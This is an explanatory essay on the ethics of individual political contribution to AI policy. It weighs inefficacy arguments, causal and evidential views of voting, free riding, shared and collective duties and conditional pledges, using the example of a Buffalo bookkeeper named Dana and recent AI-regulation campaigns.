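(These use Neyman's April figures, $700 a vote and a 1 in 50,000 chance that any one vote changes the result.)

Dana's 12 free hours before the primary would have done several times as much as her $300, though she could have given both. For someone choosing between an extra hour of paid work and an hour of phoning, the break-even wage is between $70 and $140 an hour. A bookkeeper earning $25 an hour would do more by phoning, while a lawyer earning $400 would do more by working the hour and donating the pay, at least until reaching the legal donation limit.

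The bottom row is the least realistic for Dana, who lives in Buffalo and may not know three people in Manhattan. She would also soon run out of friends to contact. Phoning strangers would probably achieve less in a general election, where Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact persuaded almost nobody.

### What have AI campaigns achieved?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Congress has not passed such a ban. The statement may have made it easier for politicians to discuss one, but nobody has measured whether it did.

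One more signature on the statement almost certainly adds very little. In an experiment that Magee describes, researchers randomly assigned 400 Change.org petitions to display 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures. Petitions that displayed more signatures attracted more new ones, though the effect was modest. A signature helps mostly by attracting others, so an early or surprising one like Bannon's probably helped far more than the 100,000th.

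Campaigns against data centers have achieved more. They have won ballot measures and seem to have influenced the White House. In March 2026 it asked Congress to override many state AI laws but to leave local authorities free to decide where data centers go. That month, AI companies signed voluntary pledges to build their own power plants. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) connects the administration's pressure on the companies with a growing backlash and rising power prices. The backlash was partly a response to those prices, so the campaigns alone don't explain the pressure.

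There is good experimental evidence for local organizing. In a trial across 15 communities in Minnesota and Wisconsin, organizers recruited 2,415 residents to campaign against alcohol sales to minors. Bars and shops in the communities with organizers became less willing to serve young people, and the police changed their practices. A New York town board usually has five members, so Dana's voice would count for much more there than in Washington. But a company that loses in one town can build in the next, and towns don't decide how companies test frontier models.

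The industry's own campaigns have a mixed record. CCIA estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the figure relies on the group's own assumptions, and it still failed to stop Connecticut's bill. The industry did better in Colorado, where Governor Jared Polis replaced the state's 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lawsuits from the AI company xAI and the Justice Department were still pending at the time. The suits probably helped, but Polis had doubts about the original law from the time he signed it. xAI also didn't face Dana's problem, because a lawsuit needs only one plaintiff.

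Opponents of federal pre-emption, which means overriding state laws with federal ones, have won repeatedly in Congress. By March 2026, Republicans had twice failed to attach it to unrelated bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft Great American AI Act would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. Trahan's proposal to let stronger state laws survive came just after her party had won the House, so the election is a more obvious cause than letters.

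Advocacy more plausibly contributed to the first victory, the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) calls Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, instrumental in stopping the moratorium. She had agreed to a five-year version but abandoned it the day before the vote, amid objections from children's safety groups and others. Tennessee also had a law protecting musicians' voices from AI copies, which gave her a separate reason to object. A letter from a Nashville songwriter that week might have helped, though many other people were telling her the same thing. Dana's senators, both Democrats, already opposed the moratorium, so a letter from her would not have affected the vote.

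## Can there be a duty to contribute without making a difference?

Some contributions have a negligible expected value. Dana's vote for Congress in November 2028 will be one of them if the underdog in her district has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning, because her vote will then have only a minute chance of changing who wins the seat. For an even clearer case, suppose that her county must hold a public hearing on a proposed data center if 5,000 residents have signed a petition by Friday. The clerk has already verified 8,000 signatures without Dana's, so adding hers has no chance of changing whether the hearing takes place.

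Many people would still say that Dana ought to vote, and some that she ought to sign. Philosophers have defended these judgments by appealing to helping, causation, fairness, participation and the tendency of similar people to choose alike.

### Helping without deciding

Nefsky thinks a contribution can help even if it makes no difference, but accepts that some contributions are useless. Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, sets out the test that Nefsky uses to tell them apart. Suppose Dana's act could be part of what causes an outcome. It could then help to bring that outcome about if and only if three things are true when she acts:

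1. The outcome may happen.
2. The outcome may fail to happen.
3. It may fail at least partly because too few people acted in that way.

Nefsky illustrates the third condition with a driver who has paid a parking meter until six o'clock, when parking becomes free, and then adds more money. The police see time left on the meter and don't write a ticket. The extra money is part of the reason they don't, but it doesn't help, because nobody could have gotten a ticket for failing to pay after six.

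A vote in a close national election passes the test because the candidate may lose for lack of votes, even though nobody expects a margin of one. Dana's signature fails it because the hearing can't fall through for lack of signatures. Signing could still help with something else, such as persuading the county legislators who will vote after the hearing. Her vote in the safe district barely passes, since an upset is possible in theory, whichever side she supports.

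Nefsky argues that any solution must show how the act helps. Suppose a friend urges Dana to write to an undecided senator out of solidarity with the other letter writers. If her letter is useless to the campaign, she could show just as much solidarity by wearing a T-shirt with the campaign's slogan. But thousands of people wearing T-shirts at home won't get a bill passed, so solidarity doesn't explain why she should do what works when enough people do it. The friend might answer that Dana should do her part of the campaign's work, but a useless letter isn't part of that work. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky argues that appeals to virtue and to Kant's ethics face the same dilemma. A generous person, for instance, doesn't make donations that do no good.

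This is a good argument against changing the subject, but it doesn't prove that acts that look useless help. Someone could accept all of it and still conclude that Dana has no reason to write.

Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact: why helping doesn't do the trick*, gives the best grounds for suspecting that to help is just to make a difference. Nefsky says a reason to help is stronger when more is at stake, when the act's causal contribution is larger, and when the chances of the outcome are closer to 50-50. Asker points out that the last two factors can shrink the reason to almost nothing. For example, a person who stops buying chicken makes a small contribution to closing factory farms, which new laws might close anyway. Nefsky objects that expected value sometimes gives people only weak reasons, and Asker replies that helping does too.

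A rough calculation supports Asker. In an earlier example, the better candidate was worth $300 million to a district of 300,000 voters. If one vote makes 1/300,000 of the contribution, its share of the stakes is $1,000, before any discount for how settled the race is. A 1 in 300,000 chance of deciding the race is also worth $1,000. Nefsky doesn't propose multiplying the factors like this, but needs some discount of this kind for a drop of water to count for less than a pint.

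The two ideas give different answers if there are no thresholds. If one pint could never make any of the thirsty men feel better, adding it has no expected value, but it still passes Nefsky's test. Fanciullo doubts that passing the test gives anyone a reason to act. Suppose nobody else has water to give, and a machine will release either 9,999 pints into the cart or none. Your pint would go unnoticed among 9,999 and do nothing alone, so adding it seems pointless. Yet adding it seems to pass Nefsky's test, because the men may stay thirsty for lack of water.

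Nefsky could answer that the conditions apply only to acts, and machines don't act. But suppose 9,999 machines might each release one pint. On this answer, you have no reason to add your own pint, though you would have a good reason if the machines were people who were just as likely to give. Fanciullo finds this implausible, and it is hard to disagree.

Nefsky's view fits the way many people think about voting in a close election. It gives Dana only a weak reason to help in her safe district, and the expected value is low there for much the same reason. Nefsky also doesn't think that every missed chance to help is wrong. In a 2016 guest post, *Featured Philosop-her*, Nefsky argues that the duty is to contribute often enough over time.

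### Four votes to one

Suppose that on a five-member town board, Ann, Ben, Cleo and Dev vote to reject a data center and Eve votes to approve it. If Ann had stayed home, the board would still have rejected it by 3 to 1, so her vote made no difference, and the same is true of Ben's, Cleo's and Dev's. Yet it would be strange to conclude that none of the four caused the rejection.

*Are Citizens Causally Responsible for Voting Outcomes?* (Nick, 2021) applies to elections a test that the legal scholar Richard Wright developed for such cases in 1985. Under this test, known as the NESS test, an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Three votes are enough to win on a five-member board, so Ann's, Ben's and Cleo's votes form a sufficient set. Without Ann's vote, the other two are not enough, so her vote was a cause. Each of the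 four votes to reject belongs to three such sets of three votes, while Eve's vote belongs to none.

The test works the same way for large numbers. If a House candidate wins by 200,000 votes to 100,000, each of the 200,000 was a cause of the victory. Goldman (1999), in *Why Citizens Should Vote*, bases a moral case for voting on this kind of causal contribution. Goldman argues that people are responsible for results they contribute to, so they deserve moral credit for helping to elect a good candidate even in a landslide. Votes for the loser count as working against the result. Mladenović and Vasić (2024), in *A New Solution to the Rational Voter Paradox*, use Goldman's idea to explain why voting can be rational.

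Nick argues that non-voters also pass the test for being a cause if there are enough of them to have changed the result. In the district above, if 150,000 eligible people didn't vote, each of them also helped cause the outcome. Nick counts this as an advantage, because it explains how people can be responsible for a result they did nothing to prevent.

Whether a contribution is a cause can also depend on the order of events, which is a problem. Wright imagines seven people who each release one unit of pollution, when five units are enough to injure someone. Each unit is a cause if all seven arrive together, but if five arrive first and do the damage, the last two are not causes. Goldman replies that votes in an election count as simultaneous, whatever order people cast them in. If Dana's county counts all the signatures together on Friday, hers will be a cause of the hearing. But if the rules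 trigger a hearing as soon as the clerk verifies the 5,000th name, her signature will come too late to be a cause. It is hard to believe that whether she ought to sign depends on how the county counts signatures.

A deeper objection is that even if these votes and signatures are causes, it is unclear why that should matter. The blog post *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015) raises this objection to Goldman. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* develops it by arguing that if people should do whatever is most likely to make them a cause of something good, they should go to considerable trouble to support candidates who are certain to win.

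The petition shows how odd that would be. Suppose Dana has time to sign only one of two petitions for equally important hearings. One has 8,000 signatures and the other has 4,990, with an hour to go. If the clerk counts all signatures together, Dana is certain to be a cause of the first hearing but may not be a cause of the second. Yet someone who wants hearings held should obviously sign the second petition.

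In a safe district, Goldman's account also gives more credit to people who back the expected winner, since votes for the other side only reduce the margin. Causal involvement may matter when people ask afterward who is responsible for a result, but Goldman's account gives it too much weight as a guide to deciding what to do beforehand.

### Is Dana a free rider?

Dana will benefit from a good AI law whether or not she helped to pass it. If other people give up their evenings to get it passed while she stays home, she seems to be taking advantage of them. *Arguments for a Duty to Vote*, a chapter in Jason Brennan's book *The Ethics of Voting*, outlines a similar argument that non-voters get good government without contributing to it, much like people who don't pay their taxes.

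The comparison with taxes is weaker than it looks, because Dana doesn't make other people do more by staying home on election day. If she evades her taxes, other people have to pay a little more or get by with a little less. Glover made a similar point with eight people who need to push a car uphill, though six could manage it. If two of them stand and watch, the other six have to push harder.

The philosopher Garrett Cullity has a version of the argument that applies even when a person who doesn't contribute adds to no one's burden. If a group ought to achieve something together and its members are doing the work, it is unfair for one of them to leave it to the rest. Nefsky replies by adding a man called Small to the people pushing the car. Small has the muscles of a two-year-old, so however hard he pushes, the car goes no faster and the others have no less to do. Pushing can't be his fair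 share of the work if it gets none of the work done. But if he can do something useful, fairness may require him to do that.

Signing the petition is like Small's pushing, because the signers have already secured the hearing. But someone still has to read the developer's application and prepare questions for the hearing, and Dana, as a bookkeeper, might be good at checking the application's figures. If she owes the campaign anything, checking them would be a better contribution than adding the 8,001st signature. In the safe district, too, fairness gives her a better reason to do something useful elsewhere than to add to a huge majority.

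Cullity's argument also applies only after other people have started contributing, because until then nobody is leaving the work to anyone. It therefore gives nobody a reason to write the first letter of a campaign, even though early contributions are often the most valuable. Cullity accepts that a group's duty doesn't automatically give each member a duty.

### What if everyone stayed home?

People often answer Dana's argument by asking what would happen if everyone reasoned as she does. If nobody voted, nobody would be elected. Dana can reply that not everyone will stay home, and that her choice won't cause them to. But the question can also be a test of whether she is making an exception of herself. In Kant's version, the test is whether she could consistently will that everyone act on her principle.

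Whether a voter can will that everyone follow her principle depends on how we describe it. If it is "stay home whenever I have something better to do", she can't will that everyone follow it and also will that voters elect good legislators. But suppose it is "stay home when my side will win or lose by a huge margin anyway". If everyone in a safe district followed that rule and enough people stayed home, the district would stop being safe, so the rule would no longer apply and they would vote again. However, people can't see one another's decisions in time, so a whole party might stay home because each member trusts the same confident forecast.

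That is a good reason for Dana to be careful about calling a race safe, but not a reason to sign the petition, because she knows the clerk's count. If everyone in the county followed the rule "don't sign once the petition has enough verified signatures", the hearing would still take place.

She might instead describe her principle as refusing to help people who need it, which Kant thought nobody could will as a universal law. But Nefsky points out that this description fits only if contributing would help, and whether it would is the question we started with.

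Asking "What if everyone did that?" can also lead people to do things that achieve nothing. The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) describes a case in which everyone else will certainly cause a harmful outcome, whatever one person does. That person has no reason to try, futilely, to cooperate, and the others are at fault.

### Adding a quarter

In 2020 the philosophers Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren proposed that people have a reason to take part in groups that do good, even if their own contribution makes no difference. Many outcomes depend on a quantity that people add to, such as the water in the cart, the greenhouse gas in the atmosphere or the number of names on a petition. On Wieland and van Oeveren's account, a person participates, even without intending to join anything, if she adds to the quantity and it brings about the outcome because enough others add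 to it too.

Dana would clearly participate by signing. In a 2023 reply to this account, Nefsky imagines three walkers who meet two starving hikers beside a vending machine. A granola bar costs $4, and the machine gives no change. One walker has a $10 bill, another has a $5 bill and the third has only a quarter. The two bills buy three bars, and adding the quarter brings the total to $15.25, which still buys only three. On Wieland and van Oeveren's account, the third walker has a moral reason to put the quarter in, because it adds to the money in the machine. Nefsky finds this implausible, and so will most people who don't assume that the quarter might help.

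Nefsky also objects that the account can't explain why anyone should give a whole pint of water. Wieland and van Oeveren say participation doesn't come in degrees, so someone who adds one drop participates as fully as someone who adds a pint. But if everyone added only a drop, the men would stay thirsty.

Nefsky compares the original desert case with one in which Bill Gates has set up a perfectly reliable machine that will fill the rest of the cart no matter how much people pour. Surely people have more reason to pour when the men's relief depends on what they do, but on the 2020 account the reason is equally strong in both cases. Wieland revised the account in 2022 so that a reason to participate gets stronger as the group becomes more certain to succeed. Dana would then have the strongest possible reason to sign a petition that is certain to succeed without her, and a weaker reason to sign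 one that might fail.

On Wieland's revision, a vote for a sure winner in a safe district would also count for more than a vote for the same candidate in a close race. The revision may suit the question of whether to join in a harm that will happen anyway, as Nefsky suggests, but it is a poor guide for campaigners deciding where to work.

### If people like Dana vote

If voters who share Dana's concerns tend to decide as she does, her decision to vote is also evidence that many of them will vote, even though it doesn't cause them to.

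Whether that gives her a reason depends on an old dispute about Newcomb's problem. A being that has always predicted people's choices correctly offers you two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the being predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Causal decision theory recommends the act that would bring about the best results. It favors taking both boxes, because the $1 million is already there or it isn't, and you get $1,000 more either way. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that is the best evidence of good results. It favors taking only the second box, because people who do so find $1 million in it.

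*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* applies this dispute to national elections. In its main example, a voter in New Jersey supports a presidential candidate who has well over a 99% chance of winning the state. The vote will almost certainly have no effect, but it may be good evidence about what similar voters will do in swing states.

Some invented figures show how far apart the two theories can be. Suppose ten million Americans care about AI policy for much the same reasons as Dana, and she thinks that either 60% or 70% of them will vote in 2028, with equal probability. Their candidate for president has a 40% chance of winning at the lower turnout and a 60% chance at the higher one. If Dana treats herself as a typical member of the group, the probability of high turnout is

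0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.6) ≈ 54% if she votes

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.4) ≈ 43% if she stays home

The candidate's chance of winning is therefore about 50.8% if she votes and 48.6% if she doesn't. If the better result is worth $33 billion, as in Jason Brennan's example, that difference of 2.2 percentage points is worth about $725 million.

| Voter | Value of voting, causal theory | Value of voting, evidential theory |
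|---|---|---|
| Member of the group in a swing state | $1,650 | $725 million |
| Dana in New York | $1.65 | $725 million |

(The causal figures assume a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election from a swing state, which is an optimistic published estimate, and an invented 1 in 10 billion chance from New York. Both are halved for ties.)

Better polls would reduce the evidential figure, but perhaps not by enough to matter. If Dana knew that turnout in her group would be either 64.9% or 65.1%, and that the candidate's chances would be 49.8% or 50.2% respectively, her vote would still be worth about $290,000. Opponents pose a more awkward problem, because whatever brings Dana to the polls may also bring out people who fear losing their jobs because of AI rules. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* correctly argues that the two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly, but they could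 still largely cancel.

*The One-Boxer Argument for Voting*, a blog post from the 2012 election, doubts that many voters could use this reasoning. On its account, a voter needs good grounds for thinking that her own inclination reliably indicates who will win, and about half of voters back the loser. This requirement is too strict. In the example above, Dana's vote has enormous evidential value even though it shifts the odds by only 2.2 points and is therefore a very unreliable guide to the winner.

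A more serious objection is that Dana already knows, before she decides, how worried she is about AI, how tired she is and what she thinks of the candidates. If these are the things she has in common with other voters, she can already infer from them most of what she could learn about turnout from her decision. Whether she votes may then add almost no evidence, and the evidential figure could fall close to the causal one.

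Even if the correlation survives, the $725 million doesn't measure anything Dana does for the country, because her staying home wouldn't cause anyone else to stay home. Evidential theorists can reply that people who follow their theory do better in Newcomb's problem, and that a group of similar voters who all follow causal theory may lose an election they could have won. But their theory also implies, as *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* admits, that someone who has always voted for the loser could have a duty to vote for the worse candidate, which is a strange duty to derive from wanting the better one to win.

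Evidential theory gives Dana a reason to vote in her safe House district if her vote is evidence that similar people are voting in competitive ones. It gives her no such reason to sign the petition for the sake of the hearing, which will take place whether or not people like her sign. At most, her signature would be evidence that similar people in other counties are signing petitions that still need names.

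## Is the duty shared, and what does a shared duty ask of each person?

Dana can't get a federal AI law passed on her own, so she can't have a duty to do that. But a large part of the American public could do it together, and some philosophers think a group like that can have a duty to act. This would be a shared duty, one that falls on several people together and that none of them could meet alone. If these philosophers are right, Dana should first ask what the group can do, and only then what her own vote or letter would add.

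Activists facing climate change or a fascist takeover tend to think that "we" can deal with the problem, that we therefore have to, and that each person has to help if the chance of success is good enough. Björnsson calls this the activist's perspective in *On individual and shared obligations* and tries to show that it makes sense, but doesn't claim to prove it correct.

### The cat in the tree

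Björnsson starts with the duties of one person. On his account, someone has a duty to do something if not doing it would be bad, and if she would be sure to do it if she cared as much as morality can demand. Caring means being disposed to notice what matters and to spend time, thought and money on it. A woman who forgets to feed her dog because she hardly cares about it has failed in a duty, but she hasn't if the dog goes unfed because she is unconscious in a hospital.

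Björnsson then applies the same definition to several people. Some teenagers have chased a cat up a tree, and putting up the ladder takes at least two of them. If they all cared enough about the cat, they would organize and get it down, so they share a duty to do so. People can also share a duty that needs no organizing. If each teenager cared enough about an elderly neighbor, each would keep the noise down at night, and she would sleep.

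Caring may not be enough in politics, where each person may conclude that one more letter changes nothing. Björnsson thinks that caring people feel drawn to join efforts that promote what they care about, but that they also weigh the expected value of what they do, so the account still needs the calculations from earlier cases. Nor does it require people to join an effort regardless of what their joining would achieve. Björnsson imagines someone on a rocky shore who could either join a rescue without improving its chances or make it slightly easier for another swimmer to climb out, and thinks it is better to help the other swimmer.

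A further problem is that people disagree about which AI policies to adopt. Dana may want compulsory audits of frontier models while her brother fears that audits will delay new medicines, and both may already care enough. If everyone cared more, both sides would campaign harder, and either might win. By Björnsson's test, which depends on what would happen if everyone cared enough, the public as a whole would then have no shared duty to pass either side's law. It might still share a duty to do something that caring people on both sides would support, such as finding out how often AI systems cause serious accidents. People who already agree on a law could also share a duty among themselves to pursue it, but their opponents could claim the same kind of duty.

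### "What should we do?"

In *Collective Moral Obligations*, Schwenkenbecher (2019) starts with how a person decides what to do. Two hikers find a third trapped under a fallen tree, which they can lift only together. Each might think, "I should lift if the other one does." But if each waits for the other to start, neither will lift. And if both walk away, neither has broken that conditional duty, even though the trapped hiker will probably die.

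Schwenkenbecher thinks the hikers should instead start by asking what "we" should do, see that lifting the tree together is best, and then each work out her own part, which may include calling the other one over. Schwenkenbecher calls this we-reasoning. People share a duty if each, thinking conscientiously, has reason to believe that a joint option is morally best, to include it among her options, and to work out her own part from it. They must also be able to carry it out together without taking on an unreasonable burden or neglecting a more important duty.

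A rescue at a train station in Perth, Australia, is a closer match for politics. In 2014 a man got trapped between a train and the platform, and dozens of commuters pushed the train until it tilted and he was free. Any of them could have reasoned that one more person pushing was unlikely to matter. Schwenkenbecher thinks we-reasoning better explains what they did, but concedes in a later paper (in *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change*, Campbell and Torpman, 2024) that such examples don't prove that people reason this way about morality, or that they ought to. The commuters may simply have hoped that their push would help.

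The same paper gives a rescue case with numbers. Two people on a beach can save a swimmer by working a winch together, which has a moral value of 10. Each could instead go for a lifeguard, which is less likely to work and has a value of 3. Working the winch alone achieves nothing. If the chance that the other person comes to the winch is p, going to the winch is the better choice when

10 × p > 3

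so it is better whenever p is above 30%. A rescuer can work this out without any we-reasoning. Schwenkenbecher replies to a similar objection that expected value doesn't produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by letting the other down, whatever the other does. But two people who rank all the outcomes alike can't be in a prisoner's dilemma, and both rescuers want the swimmer saved.

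We-reasoning is probably more useful for finding options than for choosing between them. Someone who asks only what she can do alone may never think of the winch. She may also treat other people's reluctance as fixed, although Schwenkenbecher points out that most of us would try to talk a hesitant hiker into helping.

### Can a crowd have a duty?

The people in Buffalo who worry about AI policy have no meetings, no leader and no way to make decisions as a group. Many philosophers think that only moral agents can have duties, and an unorganized group like this doesn't seem to be one because it can't consider reasons or form a plan. It is therefore unclear who should act on any duty it has.

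Stephanie Collins makes this objection in *Group Duties*. She divides groups into combinations, coalitions and collectives, and only collectives have both shared goals and a shared way of making decisions (Gendreau 2020, in a review of the book). On her view, as Björnsson summarizes it in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, only a group with a decision procedure can have a duty. Saying that any other group has a duty should be taken to mean that each member has a duty to coordinate with the rest. In some cases, members may have to turn the crowd into a group that can decide and act.

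Björnsson agrees that a crowd isn't an agent, but thinks its members can still share a duty because they are agents. The teenagers hold the duty together, just as they might lift the ladder together. Which description is right makes little practical difference to the cat's rescue, since the teenagers would put the ladder against the tree either way.

In Campbell and Torpman's collection, the philosopher Vuko Andrić raises a problem for this fallback by asking why anyone should help create a group just so that it can acquire a duty. I can acquire a duty to bake you a cake by promising you one, but that is no reason to promise. The natural answer is that people should organize because of the good the group would do. That is sensible, but it brings back the inefficacy problem, because a movement may form just as well without Dana.

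For national AI laws, the objection matters less than it seems, because Americans already belong to a group that can make decisions, with a constitution, a Congress and a Justice Department. Collins argues in *Beyond Individualism* that powerful states have duties and that their citizens, as members, do too, including a duty to get the state to do more of what it ought to do. Dana can therefore have a citizen's duty to press her government on AI even if the worried people of Buffalo have no duty as a crowd.

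An international AI agreement is different because there is no world legislature to pressure. Kahn (2023) argues in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* that when uncoordinated acts threaten to combine into serious harm, people have a duty to work toward institutions that can prevent it reliably, fairly and efficiently. For harms that cross borders, that could mean supporting a new international body.

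### Copying, promoting and helping

The philosopher Elizabeth Cripps discusses what one person should do if the group ought to act but hasn't in the book *Climate Change and the Moral Agent*, and summarizes the answer in a blog post for the University of Edinburgh. Cripps compares three kinds of duty a person might have: to do what a fair scheme would require of them if it existed, which Cripps calls mimicking; to promote collective action; or to help victims and reduce the harm directly.

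Mimicking makes some sense for the climate, since a person who flies less at least emits less, but it gives Dana very little to do about AI. Most safety rules would fall on developers, and under a fair scheme, a bookkeeper might only have to check AI-drafted accounts or accept slower product releases. Someone who wants lighter rules has even less to mimic. A developer could do more, such as reporting serious incidents within 72 hours now, before New York requires it in January.

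Cripps puts promotion first because it is more effective, efficient and fair, and the case is even stronger in AI policy, where private habits do so little. But private habits can affect how well promotion works. Cripps notes that people may see a climate campaigner who won't cut her own emissions as a hypocrite, and they may say the same of someone who campaigns for a pause while paying for the most expensive chatbot plan. Kahn would add a duty of restraint when serious harm is imminent and holding back could help prevent it. That duty would cover canceling a chatbot subscription only if fewer subscriptions would make AI development slower or safer.

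Dana can see the results of direct help. She could show her older clients how to recognize a cloned voice asking for money, and someone who fears overregulation could help a clinic adopt a tool that is already legal. But nobody can compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe afterward, or give patients a drug that was never developed. People who worry most about outcomes like these have the strongest reason to put promotion first.

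Who has these duties depends partly on where they come from. Cripps offers several grounds, including a duty to prevent serious suffering when doing so takes only a modest sacrifice and a duty not to cause serious harm. The duty not to cause harm applies most clearly to AI companies, their investors and perhaps their heavier users. Dana uses AI mainly to sort receipts, so her duty would have to rest on preventing suffering, or on the fact that she and everyone else would gain from good policy.

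### Who should do most?

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that people could share responsibility for an injustice without having done anything wrong. Under Young's social connection model, from the 2011 book *Responsibility for Justice*, everyone who takes part in the social processes that produce an injustice shares a responsibility to change them, which they can do only by acting with others. Kahn recalls one of Young's examples, the risk of homelessness that poor single mothers face in American cities. Zoning boards, landlords, employers and government rules all add to this risk, and most of the people involved are following accepted practice.

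Young proposed four measures of how much falls to each person.

| Measure | Who ranks high in AI policy | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Power to influence the process | A member of the House committee handling the FRONTIER Act | Very little |
| Privilege, or how much someone gains from the way things are | An AI company employee with valuable shares | She saves an hour a week on receipts |
| Interest in changing things | An illustrator losing work to AI, or a patient waiting for a drug that rules are delaying | Software may replace much of her job |
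| Collective ability, or access to a group that can already act together | An officer of a union or trade association | She belongs to a bookkeepers' association |

Privilege counts because people who gain from an arrangement usually have the means to change it. Interest is the most surprising measure because it gives extra responsibility to people the injustice already hurts. Young argued that these people know the problem best and are likely to keep pushing for a real solution. But an illustrator who has just lost half her income may have little to spare for a campaign.

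Some people rank high on several measures at once. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI development deliberately. Zvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The letter says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Few of these employees could have gotten that endorsement with a private email, but they could ask colleagues to sign with them, and their employers needed them.

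Young's measures show that these employees should do more than Dana, but not how much more or how to compare someone who has power with someone who has only an interest. The model is also easier to apply to higher electricity bills near data centers, which look like the injustices Young had in mind, than to a risk that threatens everyone, including the people creating it.

### Five hundred people and one Saturday

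The members of Dana's bookkeepers' association can already act together. Most people who agree with her about AI have no such group, but they may not need a permanent one.

Suppose Dana and 499 other people in her congressional district would each give up a Saturday to lobby their representative if enough others did. If at least 200 come, the representative will back an amendment, and this support is worth $60,000 to the public. If fewer come, nothing will happen. A Saturday costs each person $200, so a visit by exactly 200 people would cost $40,000. That is less than the support is worth, so the group should go. But anyone who expects only 40 others to come has no reason to join them, and if all 500 think this way, they will all stay home.

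An organizer can help by collecting conditional pledges. Everyone who signs promises to come if at least 200 people sign, and nobody has to come if fewer do. Suppose Dana has no idea how many of the other 499 people will take part, so that every number from 0 to 499 is equally likely. She has a 1 in 500 chance of being the 200th person, which makes her participation worth $120 with or without the pledge. The pledge lowers her expected cost because she doesn't have to come if fewer than 200 people sign.

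| Arrangement | Expected benefit | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dana just turns up | $120 | $200 |
| She signs a pledge and the list stays open | $120 | $120.40 |
| She signs early and the list closes at 200 names | $120 | 40 cents |

With an open list, Dana gives up her Saturday only if at least 199 others sign, which happens in 301 of the 500 cases. She never stands in a crowd that is too small, but the crowd may have up to 300 more people than it needs. Closing the list at 200 prevents this. When at least 200 others want to sign, Dana takes a place that someone else would have filled, so her day still costs her $200 but saves that person the same amount. The 40 cents is her $200 multiplied by the 1 in 500 chance that nobody could have replaced her.

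Closing the list also changes what people have reason to do after they sign. Schwenkenbecher distinguishes cases like the hikers', where everyone available has to help, from cases like the commuters', where more people are available than are needed. A closed list turns the second kind of case into the first, because if 200 people have signed and one doesn't come, the visit fails.

If each signer has a 10% chance of not coming, a list of 200 names will almost never produce 200 visitors. A list of 235 would give the organizer a better than 99% chance of having enough. The extra names bring back some slack, but each signer who comes still has about a 1 in 230 chance of being needed to reach 200. That chance is worth about $260, which is more than her Saturday is worth to her.

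Collins thinks that people have a duty to signal that they are willing to coordinate with others, and a conditional pledge is an easy way to do it. The *March to Stop Superintelligence* page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about AI risk, already collects such pledges to march in Washington for an international ban on superintelligence. The organizers will schedule the march only if they get 100,000 pledges, because they think a small march could send the wrong message. They had 1,056 pledges in mid-2026.

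MIRI, an AI research institute that supports the march, says the condition lets people be sure their presence will count. But the condition only guarantees that the march will be large. This list doesn't close, and one more marcher is hard to notice among 100,000. The better argument is for signing early. In *Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March*, the page's designer hopes that more than 1,000 signatures will make the march look possible and draw more people. Some commenters wanted to start with a march of 10,000, but the designer expected that to take about as much work as one of 100,000. One commenter found it hard to commit to an unknown date.

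Companies could also make conditional pledges, like the promise to pause that the San Francisco marchers wanted in July. Such a promise would require very little of a company unless its rivals made it too, but the companies would need a way to check that everyone had stopped.

### When the others won't come

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports that more than eight in ten likely voters backed human oversight of AI systems in a February 2026 poll of 1,004 people. The figure may overstate support, because the Future of Life Institute, which published it, campaigns for such oversight and asked people to choose between opposing statements. A month later, the smaller San Francisco protest drew a couple of hundred people at most, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Many supporters of oversight wouldn't have wanted to join that protest, but Dana can still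 safely predict that most people who agree with her about AI policy will do nothing about it.

Björnsson's account has the awkward implication that a person can share a duty without having to do anything in particular. If the other teenagers refuse to touch the ladder, the willing one has no duty of her own to help the cat down, because she can't do it alone. But she may still share a duty with the others, since they would get it down if they all cared enough.

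Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, sets a stricter condition for excusing someone from a shared duty. That person must reasonably doubt that the others will do their part and still be ready to help in case they do. This seems right. A teenager who goes home because nobody is helping has a poor excuse if the others change their minds ten minutes later and are one person short. Schwenkenbecher (2021), in *What Collective Obligations Mean for Individual Agents*, holds that everyone who shares a duty must help establish and promote the joint effort, even those who turn out not to be needed. On this view, the teenager would also have to try persuading the others before giving up.

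For Dana, standing ready could mean signing conditional pledges she would honor, staying on a mailing list and knowing enough about the main bills to act within a week, which might take an hour a month. It wouldn't require her to lobby alone when 199 other people are needed. She also shouldn't wait indefinitely if others don't join. Under the figures in the beach example, a rescuer should leave the winch and run for the lifeguard once the chance of anyone joining her falls below 30%.

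Dana can also look for a project that needs fewer people. Björnsson describes how people who care about a problem lower their target when their first plan has no realistic chance. If 200 people won't visit a member of Congress, ten might visit a member of the State Assembly, who has far fewer constituents. If nobody will join her, she can still write to the committee's staff about a badly drafted clause, or spend an afternoon helping a client who can't tell a cloned voice from his daughter's. Whether she must do extra work because others do none is a separate question about fairness.

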